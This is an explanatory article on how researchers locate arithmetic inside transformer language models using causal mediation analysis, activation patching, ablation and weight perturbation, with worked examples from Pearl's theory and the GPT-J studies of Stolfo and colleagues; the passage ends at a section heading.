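# Locating arithmetic in language models with causal mediation analysis, ablation and weight perturbation

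## How a transformer answers an arithmetic question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given the prompt "Calculate: 25+7 =", a competent model puts most of its probability on 32. It learned to add from training on text, without anyone programming an addition routine, and the ability lies somewhere among its several billion numerical parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute internally, try to find the parts that do the adding. They swap internal signals between two prompts (causal mediation analysis), delete signals (ablation), or damage the parameters (weight perturbation).

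### From prompt to answer

Almost all of this work concerns the decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT and Llama models. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments, numbers or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the tokens are "Calculate", ":", "25", "+", "7" and "=". The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in several of the arithmetic studies, each vector has 4,096 entries.

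From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds to it. Apart from small differences in symbols, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at each position as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention and m(l) is the output of its MLP layer.

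Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains many heads. At the "=" position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then transforms the vectors at these positions and adds their weighted sum to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits the head's parameters into two pairs of matrices. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and the value and output matrices transform the vectors. Because a head can draw only on its own and earlier positions, the vector at "25" can't contain information about the 7, but the vector at "7" could in principle already hold the sum.

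The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues call the entries after the nonlinearity, before the second multiplication, "neurons". *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) uses the word for the entries of the MLP's output vector, so neuron counts from two papers may refer to different things. In most models the MLP works on the stream after attention has added to it, but in GPT-J the two run in parallel on the same input.

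After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last token, here "=", by an unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. If 32 has a logit of 12, 31 has a logit of 10 and all other logits are far lower, their probabilities are about 88 and 12 percent. In these experiments, the program then usually picks the most probable token.

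Because each component adds its output to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. Modern transformers also rescale the stream before each block, so the sum holds only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant. Each term gives a component's direct contribution but leaves out its effect through later components, which is why researchers intervene on components instead of just reading off the terms. LLaMA2-7B, one of two models in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024), has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 heads to check, in addition to the neurons.

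### One answer, one token

A transformer emits one token per pass through its layers. If an answer such as 32 is a single token, the model has to produce it in one pass, so the experimenter has only one prediction to study and can measure its probability. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "mental math" for problems that a model can solve with a one-token response, without writing out any reasoning.

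The format determines which numbers researchers use. Stolfo and colleagues used operands and results from 1 to 300 because GPT-J's tokenizer splits larger integers. Mamidanna and colleagues, working mainly with Llama 3 models, used operands from 0 to 100 and answers from 0 to 999. Prompts range from bare expressions such as "25+7=" to questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?".

The model must also be able to do the arithmetic, and accuracy varies by model and by problem. Mamidanna and colleagues measured 96 percent accuracy for Llama-3-8B on A + B but 30 percent on A − B + C, and Pythia-6.9B, an older model, reached 58 percent on A + B. Stolfo and colleagues therefore put two solved examples before each question. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* goes further and keeps only the problems that the model answers correctly.

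Some models split 32 into two tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. These newer models still split longer numbers. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4. The grouping affects accuracy. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more accurate when commas in the prompt forced the groups to start from the right.

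Models with whole-number tokens and models that write digit by digit do different work at the same position, which makes arithmetic harder to locate. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use the example 347 + 231 = 578. A model with whole-number tokens must determine all three digits in the pass that starts from "=", while a digit-by-digit model needs only the 5 in that pass and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later ones.

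They tested the consequences by training small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, using all four combinations of digit-wise or whole-number input and output. They wrote numbers units first, so that carries run in the same direction as the output. Then they trained simple classifiers to read each digit of the result from the residual stream at "=". The classifiers could read only the units digit when the output was digit-wise, but all three digits by the last layer when it was a whole number. With digits in the normal order the difference was smaller, because the leading digit depends on carries from later digits. Classifier accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 with digit-wise input and from 0.12 to 0.69 with whole-number input (chance was 0.10).

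These are tiny models, about 3.4 million parameters each, and their accuracy at addition also varied with how the input was tokenized. Among the checkpoints that Baeumel and colleagues probed, those with whole-number output averaged 98.9 percent accuracy when the input was digit-wise and 85.3 percent when it was not. Even so, a map of the "=" position in a digit-wise model covers only the first digit of the answer and perhaps some preparation for the rest. Stolfo and colleagues met this problem with LLaMA 7B, so they restricted its results to single-digit numbers. In a survey of 120 conference papers on numeric reasoning from 2024 and 2025, Baeumel and colleagues found 11 that mentioned how the models tokenize numbers, and 83 that compared models across the two schemes without comment.

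### What there is to locate

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines localisation as identifying the components responsible for particular functions. Answering 25+7 involves several functions. Some part of the network must hold the operands, presumably at their own positions to begin with. Some heads must carry them towards the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Some component must compute 32 from 25 and 7, and some component, not necessarily the same one, must raise the logit of the token "32" above those of its rivals.

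A single experiment can easily fail to distinguish components that carry the operands, compute the sum or amplify the result. Changing 25 to 41 changes the activity of all of them. A head that carries the first operand is necessary for the answer but may do no adding, and a late MLP layer that strongly pushes the output towards 32 may only be amplifying a result that formed earlier. One way to distinguish these roles, used by Stolfo and colleagues, is to choose prompts with different operands and the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that still matters when the answer stays the same probably handles the operands.

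### Three ways to intervene

Activation patching, the method used in causal mediation analysis, takes two prompts and three runs. In the scheme that Zhang and Nanda describe, the experimenter first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as 25+7, and saves its activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, such as 41+12, and the experimenter records the output, which should favour 53. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the experimenter replaces the activation of a single component, such as the MLP output of layer 20 at the last token, with the value saved from the clean run. If the output shifts towards 32, that component carries information that distinguishes the two problems. In mediation analysis, the component is called a mediator, and the change that passes through it is called an indirect effect. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the operands'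 embeddings instead of substituting other numbers.

Ablation needs only one prompt. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and checks how the model's answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. A related technique blocks attention from one position to another, which removes that path for information but leaves the components at both positions in place.

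The residual stream at "=" reflects that the text is in English, that a number should come next, that the operation is addition and that the operands are 25 and 7. Ablating a component can remove its contribution to all of these at once. Patching in its activation from 41+12 changes only what differs between the two prompts, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. However, patching between these prompts will not reveal a component that detects the plus sign, because it does the same thing on both.

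Weight perturbation changes parameters. An activation belongs to one prompt and one token position, whereas a weight takes part in every computation that passes through it, for every input. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) defines a lesion as zeroing a random fraction s of the weights in one component and leaving the others at their old size. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) zeroes or scales parameters that it has singled out as important for mathematics. A third option is multiplicative noise. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, who studied picture naming and not arithmetic, replaced each selected weight w with

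w′ = w(1 + ε)

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and spread σ. They preferred noise to zeroing because it can be graded finely and, they argue, preserves the statistical structure of the activations. That argument is strongest for small σ. Theirs ran from 1.1 to 2.0, and if σ is the standard deviation, between 18 and 31 percent of the selected weights change sign.

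### Sufficient, necessary, specific

In a hypothetical circuit, head A carries the first operand to the last token, head B carries the second, and MLP layer C adds them. The clean prompt is 25+7 and the corrupted prompt is 41+12. Restoring A to its clean value in the corrupted run gives C the operands 25 and 12, so the answer is 37. Restoring B alone gives 41+7, or 48. Only restoring C brings back 32, so by this test only C is sufficient on its own. Inserting a corrupted value into the clean run changes the answer to 48 for A, 37 for B and 53 for C, so all three are necessary.

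Heimersheim and Nanda call the restoring direction denoising and the breaking direction noising, and they compare the case above to an AND gate. The opposite holds for an OR gate, such as two heads that both carry the first operand when one good copy is enough. Corrupting either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who tests one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the prompts differ only in that operand, restoring either head recovers the answer, so testing each one this way shows that both matter.

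A patch can also be sufficient to restore the answer without showing where the model computed it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation patched in at a late layer comes from a run in which every earlier component was clean, so the patch carries the effects of all of them. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer always recovers 32, even though the addition did not happen there.

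A component can be necessary for arithmetic without being specific to it. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 has a large effect on the output whatever the task. Showing that a component is specific to arithmetic requires control tasks. Stolfo and colleagues used factual questions and prompts such as "Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", where the answer is a number but requires no calculation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) uses the same expression in both tasks, with one prompt asking for the answer to 2 * 1 + 3 and another asking for the expression in words, "two times one plus three". A component that matters equally for both is more likely to process the symbols than to calculate. These tests only show specificity relative to the controls used, and almost any component will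 look specialised if the controls are too easy.

### Reasons for looking

Zhang and Nanda describe the general aims of this kind of research as finding and fixing a model's errors, steering its output and explaining abilities that appear during training. For arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues hoped that knowing the relevant components would help researchers fine-tune and prune models more precisely and correct wrong answers while the model runs. The common practice of studying only problems that the model answers correctly does not fit these aims well. It identifies the components involved in successful addition, but explaining why a model wrongly answers 31 requires showing separately which of those components failed.

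Arithmetic is also used to test interpretability methods. For *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions from pairs of one- and two-digit numbers. Few tasks make it so easy to generate many prompts with known right answers for both the clean and the corrupted versions. But knowing the right answer doesn't reveal which heads a model uses to compute it. To score methods against a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues had to train a model with the circuit built in, and they did this for a different task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. Addition in an ordinary pretrained model has no known circuit to check against, so the evidence for a claimed location has to come from agreement between methods that fail in different ways.

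## Mediation analysis before arithmetic, 2001 to 2022

The theory behind activation patching comes from medicine and social science, where statisticians wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In 2020 researchers began applying the same definitions to language models, first to study gender bias and two years later to study factual recall. Researchers reused much of the design of these studies in the arithmetic experiments that started in 2023.

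### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through aspirin, which is the mediator.

A researcher can isolate the direct route by fixing everyone's aspirin at some level and comparing patients with and without the drug. The indirect route is harder to isolate, because fixing a variable can't block the direct route. Pearl solved this by asking what would happen if an untreated patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment.

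Write 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug. Z(1) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes with the drug, and Z(0) is the amount without it. Y(0, Z(1)) is the outcome for an untreated patient who takes the with-drug amount, and E is the average over patients. Pearl's total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are then

TE = E[Y(1, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

NDE = E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

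NIE = E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

Suppose every patient takes one aspirin without the drug and three with it. Let the recovery score be 10 + 5x + 2z, where x is 1 with the drug and 0 without, and z is the number of aspirins. An untreated patient scores 12 and a treated patient 21, so the total effect is 9. A patient who gets the drug but takes only one aspirin scores 17, so the natural direct effect is 5. A patient who takes three aspirins without the drug scores 16, so the natural indirect effect is 4. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

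Adding a term xz to the score makes each aspirin work better in treated patients. The untreated patient still scores 12, but the treated patient scores 24, so the total effect rises to 12. The natural direct effect is now 6 and the natural indirect effect is still 4. The remaining 2 points, which statisticians call an interaction, appear only when the drug and the extra aspirin are both present.

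Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus the amount a treated patient loses by going back to the untreated level of aspirin. Here that loss is 24 − 18 = 6. Without the interaction, it would equal the natural indirect effect, and the total would be the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) points out that with a product term like xz, reversing the treatment also does not simply flip an effect's sign.

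Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though giving the drug cures the patient.

### Neurons and attention heads as mediators

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a sentence as the unit of study and a component of GPT-2 as the mediator. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they divided the model's probability for "he" (3.1 percent) by its probability for "she" (22.4 percent), which gave a ratio of 0.14. The treatment, changing "nurse" to "man", raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured the total effect as the change relative to the starting ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or 92.6.

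To find a neuron's natural indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had when the word was "man". To find the natural direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They repeated this on 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions, and always intervened at the profession word.

The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the probabilities of two continuations. The mediator was the set of attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. A greedy search that added the most helpful head at each step chose its first six from layers 4 and 5. About 4 percent of neurons were enough to match the effect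 of changing all the neurons, and more than half of those were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it.

These figures show that a few components can have a large effect, but not that the others have none. Vig and colleagues note that many heads reduce the effect, so ten heads that increase it can match the total effect of all heads combined.

They also checked whether effects add up. For heads, the separate indirect effects summed to within about 11 percent of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model, and the direct and indirect effects summed approximately to the total effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically. Part of the gap may instead come from using a ratio as the measure. For example, ten independent changes that each double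 the ratio have separate effects of 1, which sum to 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024.

### Tracing facts with noise

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to look for where a model recalls facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and used the three runs of activation patching, but with noise instead of a second prompt.

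In the clean run, the program saves the residual stream at every layer and position and records the probability of the right answer.

The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The model then usually gets the answer wrong.

The patched run also starts from noised embeddings, but the program overwrites the residual stream at one layer and position with the vector from the clean run. Later layers then recompute their outputs from this mixture of noised and clean vectors. The program repeats the patched run for every layer and position. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL has 480 layer-position pairs, so a complete map takes 480 patched runs for each noise sample. Meng and colleagues drew ten noise samples per prompt.

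If P is the probability of the right answer, the two effects are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)

The indirect effect is Pearl's NIE, with the noised prompt as the untreated condition. Stolfo and colleagues later devised a different score for arithmetic.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that the model knew. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a total effect they report as 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. States near the end of the network at the prompt's last token also had large effects, which was expected, but the effect at the earlier site was a new finding.

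Because a residual-stream vector includes the outputs of every earlier layer, Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring a window of MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They plot the MLP peak at layer 17, but the window covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. Zhang and Nanda later found that patching a window of layers together produces a more pronounced peak than patching each layer separately and adding up the effects.

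Another experiment gives better evidence that the MLP layers matter. Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states in early layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring those in later layers mostly still did. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

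Some prompts are exceptions to these averages. In one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, restoring the state at "Mitsubishi" mattered more than restoring the state at "Electric", the last token of the name. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies the same three runs to a model that processes speech.

### What the method assumes

Confounding is the main obstacle to mediation analysis in people. Researchers cannot observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, so they have to estimate natural effects from other people, using assumptions about what else affects the mediator and the outcome. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, attributes 32.6 percent of a fall in quality scores on one task to document length. This estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both length and quality,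 an assumption the paper concedes may be false.

According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025), if an earlier mediator affects both a later one and the outcome, researchers can't determine the later one's natural effects without further assumptions, even if they have measured every variable. Every transformer layer after the first is a later mediator of this kind. But an experimenter can run the same prompt as often as necessary and set any activation to any value, and so can calculate every quantity in Pearl's definitions directly. The results are exact for the chosen model and prompts, but using them to locate a skill still requires several assumptions.

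Patching misses any component that behaves the same on both prompts, so the contrasting prompt has to change whatever the component responds to. A well-studied case is GPT-2 small's ability to continue "John and Mary went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in the clean run with corrupted ones and ranked the 144 attention heads by how much damage this did. One head that helps detect the repeated name ranked second when the contrasting prompt used three unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 when the prompt only swapped the names and so still repeated one.

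Later layers also have to respond normally to the patch. If the prompt is 41+12 and one head's output comes from 25+7, the residual stream carries traces of two problems, a combination that real prompts may never produce. Replacing the output with zeros or an average can be worse. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), citing earlier work, gives this as a reason to use values from real inputs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a point the activations never reach. The noised embeddings used by Meng and colleagues don't correspond to any token, and researchers later disputed how much this affected the resulting maps.

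The results also depend on the choice of units. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, restoring the residual stream at a single layer had a large effect, restoring one MLP output had almost none, and restoring ten MLP outputs had a large effect. A claim that a computation happens "in layer 17" therefore means something different in each case. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argues that interpretability research often leaves its causal units undefined.

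A search can also miss components because of the output it measures. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, earlier researchers had found a component that promotes the next number in a list, but no components that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that component's activation as the output to explain, and found a chain leading to it, from detectors of individual numbers to detectors of number sequences. A search for arithmetic components that measures only effects on the final answer could similarly miss preparatory steps.

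Finally, adding up the effects of separate components assumes that they do not interact.

### The maximum and the minimum

A hypothetical network has two components, a and b, which both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Its output is either the larger or the smaller of the two values.

| Run | a | b | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
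| Corrupted, with clean a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with clean b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with corrupted a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with corrupted b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total effect is 1 for both networks. With the maximum, restoring either component's clean value recovers the whole output, so each component scores 1 and the scores sum to 2. Removing either clean value changes nothing, so both score 0. With the minimum, restoring one clean value changes nothing, so each component scores 0, while removing one eliminates the whole output, so each scores 1.

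Restoring a in the corrupted run and removing b from the clean run both produce the state a = 1, b = 0. The scores differ because the first experiment compares this state with the corrupted output and the second with the clean output. The effects of single components therefore need not sum to the total effect, and they depend on the direction of patching. The maximum and minimum are numerical versions of the OR and AND gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

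Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the gap between the two directions as the interaction:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(restored) − Y(removed) + Y(corrupted)

Here "restored" is the corrupted run with one clean component, and "removed" is the clean run with the same component corrupted. The interaction is −1 for the maximum, +1 for the minimum and +2 for the aspirin example, where the two directions gave 4 and 6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the effect of restoring a component the "pure indirect effect" and the effect of removing it the "natural indirect effect", whereas Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the effect of restoring it.

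They also prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the output curves as a function of the two. This limit explains why Vig and colleagues found that effects nearly added up, since their head experiments changed one pronoun. There is less reason to expect this in arithmetic studies, where a switch from 25+7 to 41+12 replaces both operands.

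Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For the sentences about John and Mary, with unrelated names as the contrast, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

That task contains approximate versions of both toy networks. One head copies the right name to the output. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 2.58, but removing it from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29. It ranks first of 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by removal. The heads that help to detect the repeated name behave more like the minimum. Nine such heads rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one of them does by restoration, because a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names contains no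 repeated name for them to detect.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the pure maximum in a large language model, and that components with the same effect usually add to each other. Researchers had already observed a related case, backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Mueller recommends patching in both directions, which would detect either toy case.

Even that does not predict the effect of changing several components together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit for the John and Mary task with their corrupted values, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by 4.75 logits. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. With the circuit disabled, the remaining heads pushed towards the wrong name. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whole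 sets of heads while holding some later heads at their original values. On five tasks, including two-digit addition, its rankings did at least as well as those from patching each head alone.

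## The first causal map of arithmetic, 2023

Stolfo and colleagues released their study in May 2023 and presented it at the EMNLP conference that December. They concluded that attention carries the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the network use them to compute the result. Much of the later work on locating arithmetic builds on or tests this account.

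Stolfo and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used mechanistic interpretability to study mathematical reasoning in language models. A related study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, came out in the same month. They gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32, and found that the final MLP layers raise the probability of later years. That task only requires comparing numbers, whereas Stolfo and colleagues studied problems where the model must produce a number that is not in the prompt.

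### Models and questions

Most of the published maps are of GPT-J. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic.

The prompts use six question templates for each of the four basic operations, taken from work by Karpas and colleagues. The templates range from "How much is 25 plus 7?" to the bare "25 + 7 =". GPT-J got 50 pairs of prompts per template and operation, 1,200 in all, with every operand and result between 1 and 300. LLaMA and Goat got 20 pairs per template.

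Each question followed two solved examples of the same operation. *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that consistent formatting in such examples guides models more than their correctness does. The examples may therefore show GPT-J the form of an answer more than they teach it the operation.

Even with this help, GPT-J answered 67.8 percent of the questions correctly. It scored 82.8 percent on multiplication, 78.0 on subtraction, 69.3 on addition and 40.8 on division. If its errors on the two prompts of a pair are independent, it gets both right in about half the pairs. Stolfo and colleagues do not report removing the pairs with wrong answers. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), a later patching study, keeps only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly, so that ordinary errors do not confound the results.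 Filtering seems to matter little for GPT-J, since Zhang and Nanda reran the experiment on correctly answered prompts and got a similar profile of MLP effects at the last token.

### Replacing one output at a time

The procedure is the activation patching described earlier, with the prompt corrupted by changing its numbers. For example, the program inserts outputs from the run on 25+7 into the run on 41+12, one MLP or attention layer and one position at a time. Testing every neuron separately would have been impractical in a model with billions of parameters. Even mapping one component type in GPT-J layer by layer took about 15 hours on a single GPU.

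Stolfo and colleagues score each replacement with their own version of the indirect effect:

IE(z) = ½ × [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

Here z is the output that the program replaces, r is the answer to the first prompt (32) and r′ is the answer to the second (53). P is a probability in the normal run on the second prompt, and P\* is the same probability after the replacement.

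Suppose that the model, given 41+12, assigns a probability of 0.60 to 53 and 0.002 to 32. After the program replaces one MLP output, these probabilities become 0.40 and 0.05. The first fraction is (0.05 − 0.002)/0.002, or 24, and the second is (0.60 − 0.40)/0.40, or 0.5. The indirect effect is half their sum, 12.25. The first fraction dominates because its denominator is small, and Zhang and Nanda later showed that this exaggerates the peaks of the map.

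The first fraction is large if the component can produce 32 without help from other components, and the second is large if the model needs the component's normal output to reach 53. An MLP layer that holds the sum should score high on both. A component that carries only the first operand would, as in the earlier example, raise the probability of 37. This would lower the probability of 53 but barely raise that of 32, so the component would score mainly on the second fraction. Because the formula averages the two fractions, a high score isn't enough to tell which role a component plays.

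### Four sites in GPT-J

The resulting map has four areas of high effect. Two are in the first MLP layer, one at each operand. The other two, both at the last token, are attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20.

The effects at the operands were expected, because only the operands differ between the prompts and the first MLP layer affects their representation in every later layer. The two sites at the last token are more informative. The text there is the same in both prompts, so any difference in activation must have come from earlier positions through attention.

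Stolfo and colleagues also kept the operands fixed and changed the operator, for example asking for the product of 11 and 7 instead of their sum. The effects were now high in early MLP layers at the operator word, and in attention and MLP layers at the last token. When they mapped the four operations separately, the last-token MLP effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for each one. The height of the peak varied by operation, which they link to how well GPT-J performs each one.

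The order of the layers fits the idea that attention delivers the operands and MLP layers then process them. At the last token, attention has its largest effect in layer 13. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the MLP in layer 14 is the first that can receive this attention output.

However, the map alone doesn't show that the late MLP layers hold the result. They might hold the operands, with the addition happening later.

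### Same answer, different operands

Stolfo and colleagues then repeated the experiment on pairs of problems with different operands but the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Swapping components that carry operands should still have an effect, but a component that carries only the result should have much the same output on both prompts, so swapping it should change little.

The first MLP layer at the operands still had a large effect. The effect of attention at the last token had almost the same profile across layers and again peaked at layer 13. The effect of the late MLP layers at the last token fell sharply, and the largest MLP effects there were now in layers 14 to 18 instead of layers 19 and 20. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention carries information about the operands and that the MLP layers around layer 20 add information about the result.

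Part of the fall in height comes from the formula. When r and r′ are the same number, it reduces to

IE(z) = (k − 1)² / 2k

where k is the answer's probability after the replacement divided by its probability before. This can't be negative, and it does not depend on whether the replacement helped or hurt: doubling the probability of 32 and halving it both give 0.25. There is also no longer a tiny starting probability in the denominator. If the model begins with a probability of 0.5 for the right answer, k can't exceed 2. In the original experiment, a rise from 0.002 to 0.05 was enough for a score above 12.

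The shift between layers is harder to explain this way, since the same formula applies to both sets of MLP layers. Stolfo and colleagues also counted how often a replacement changed the model's top answer when both problems had the same result. Replacing the MLP output in layers 19 and 20 was more likely to turn a wrong answer into the right one, while replacing it in layers 14 to 17 was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. This would be expected if the later layers hold a result valid for both problems while the earlier ones are still processing particular operands. The test compares only the top answers, so small probabilities can't inflate it. It also includes problems that GPT-J gets wrong, which a filtered dataset would have excluded.

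As a further check, they replaced the ratios in the formula with differences in log probability. The same sites stood out.

### The share of the late MLP layers

To compare models, Stolfo and colleagues defined the relative importance (RI) of a set of MLP layers:

RI(M\*) = Σ log(IE(m) + 1) over m in M\* / Σ log(IE(m) + 1) over m in M

M contains the MLP layers at all positions, and M\* contains only those in the second half of the network at the last token. RI is therefore the share of the total MLP effect that comes from M\*, measured on a logarithmic scale that reduces the weight of extreme values.

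| Model and questions | Accuracy | RI, different answers | RI, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two operands | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, two operands | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B, two operands | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat, two operands | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, after fine-tuning | 39.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

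In GPT-J, the share fell from 40.2 to 4.4 percent when the two problems had the same answer. It also fell in every other model, and in GPT-J when the numbers were written as words, such as "two" instead of "2". In the operator experiment, which kept the operands fixed, the share was 31.4 percent.

The logarithm makes RI sensitive to the overall scale of the effects, so the size of these drops calls for some caution. Suppose the MLP layers at the operands have a combined effect of 100, counted as a single component, and those at the last token have an effect of 10, which gives a late share of 34 percent. If both effects shrink a hundredfold, to 1 and 0.1, the late share falls to 12 percent, although the ratio between them is the same. Effects are generally smaller when the answers match, so some of the ninefold drop in GPT-J may reflect scale. Agreement between the models doesn't rule this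 out, because all the figures come from the same formula.

A higher share also doesn't go with higher accuracy. Among the pretrained models, Pythia has the largest share and the lowest accuracy on two-operand questions. But the comparison with LLaMA and Goat is loose, because their tokenizer splits numbers into digits and Stolfo and colleagues tested them only on problems with single-digit answers. The operands could be longer, and the notes that accompany the researchers' code, *Mechanistically Interpreting Arithmetic in LLMs*, list 164 − 159 as a valid prompt.

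### Teaching a model three operands

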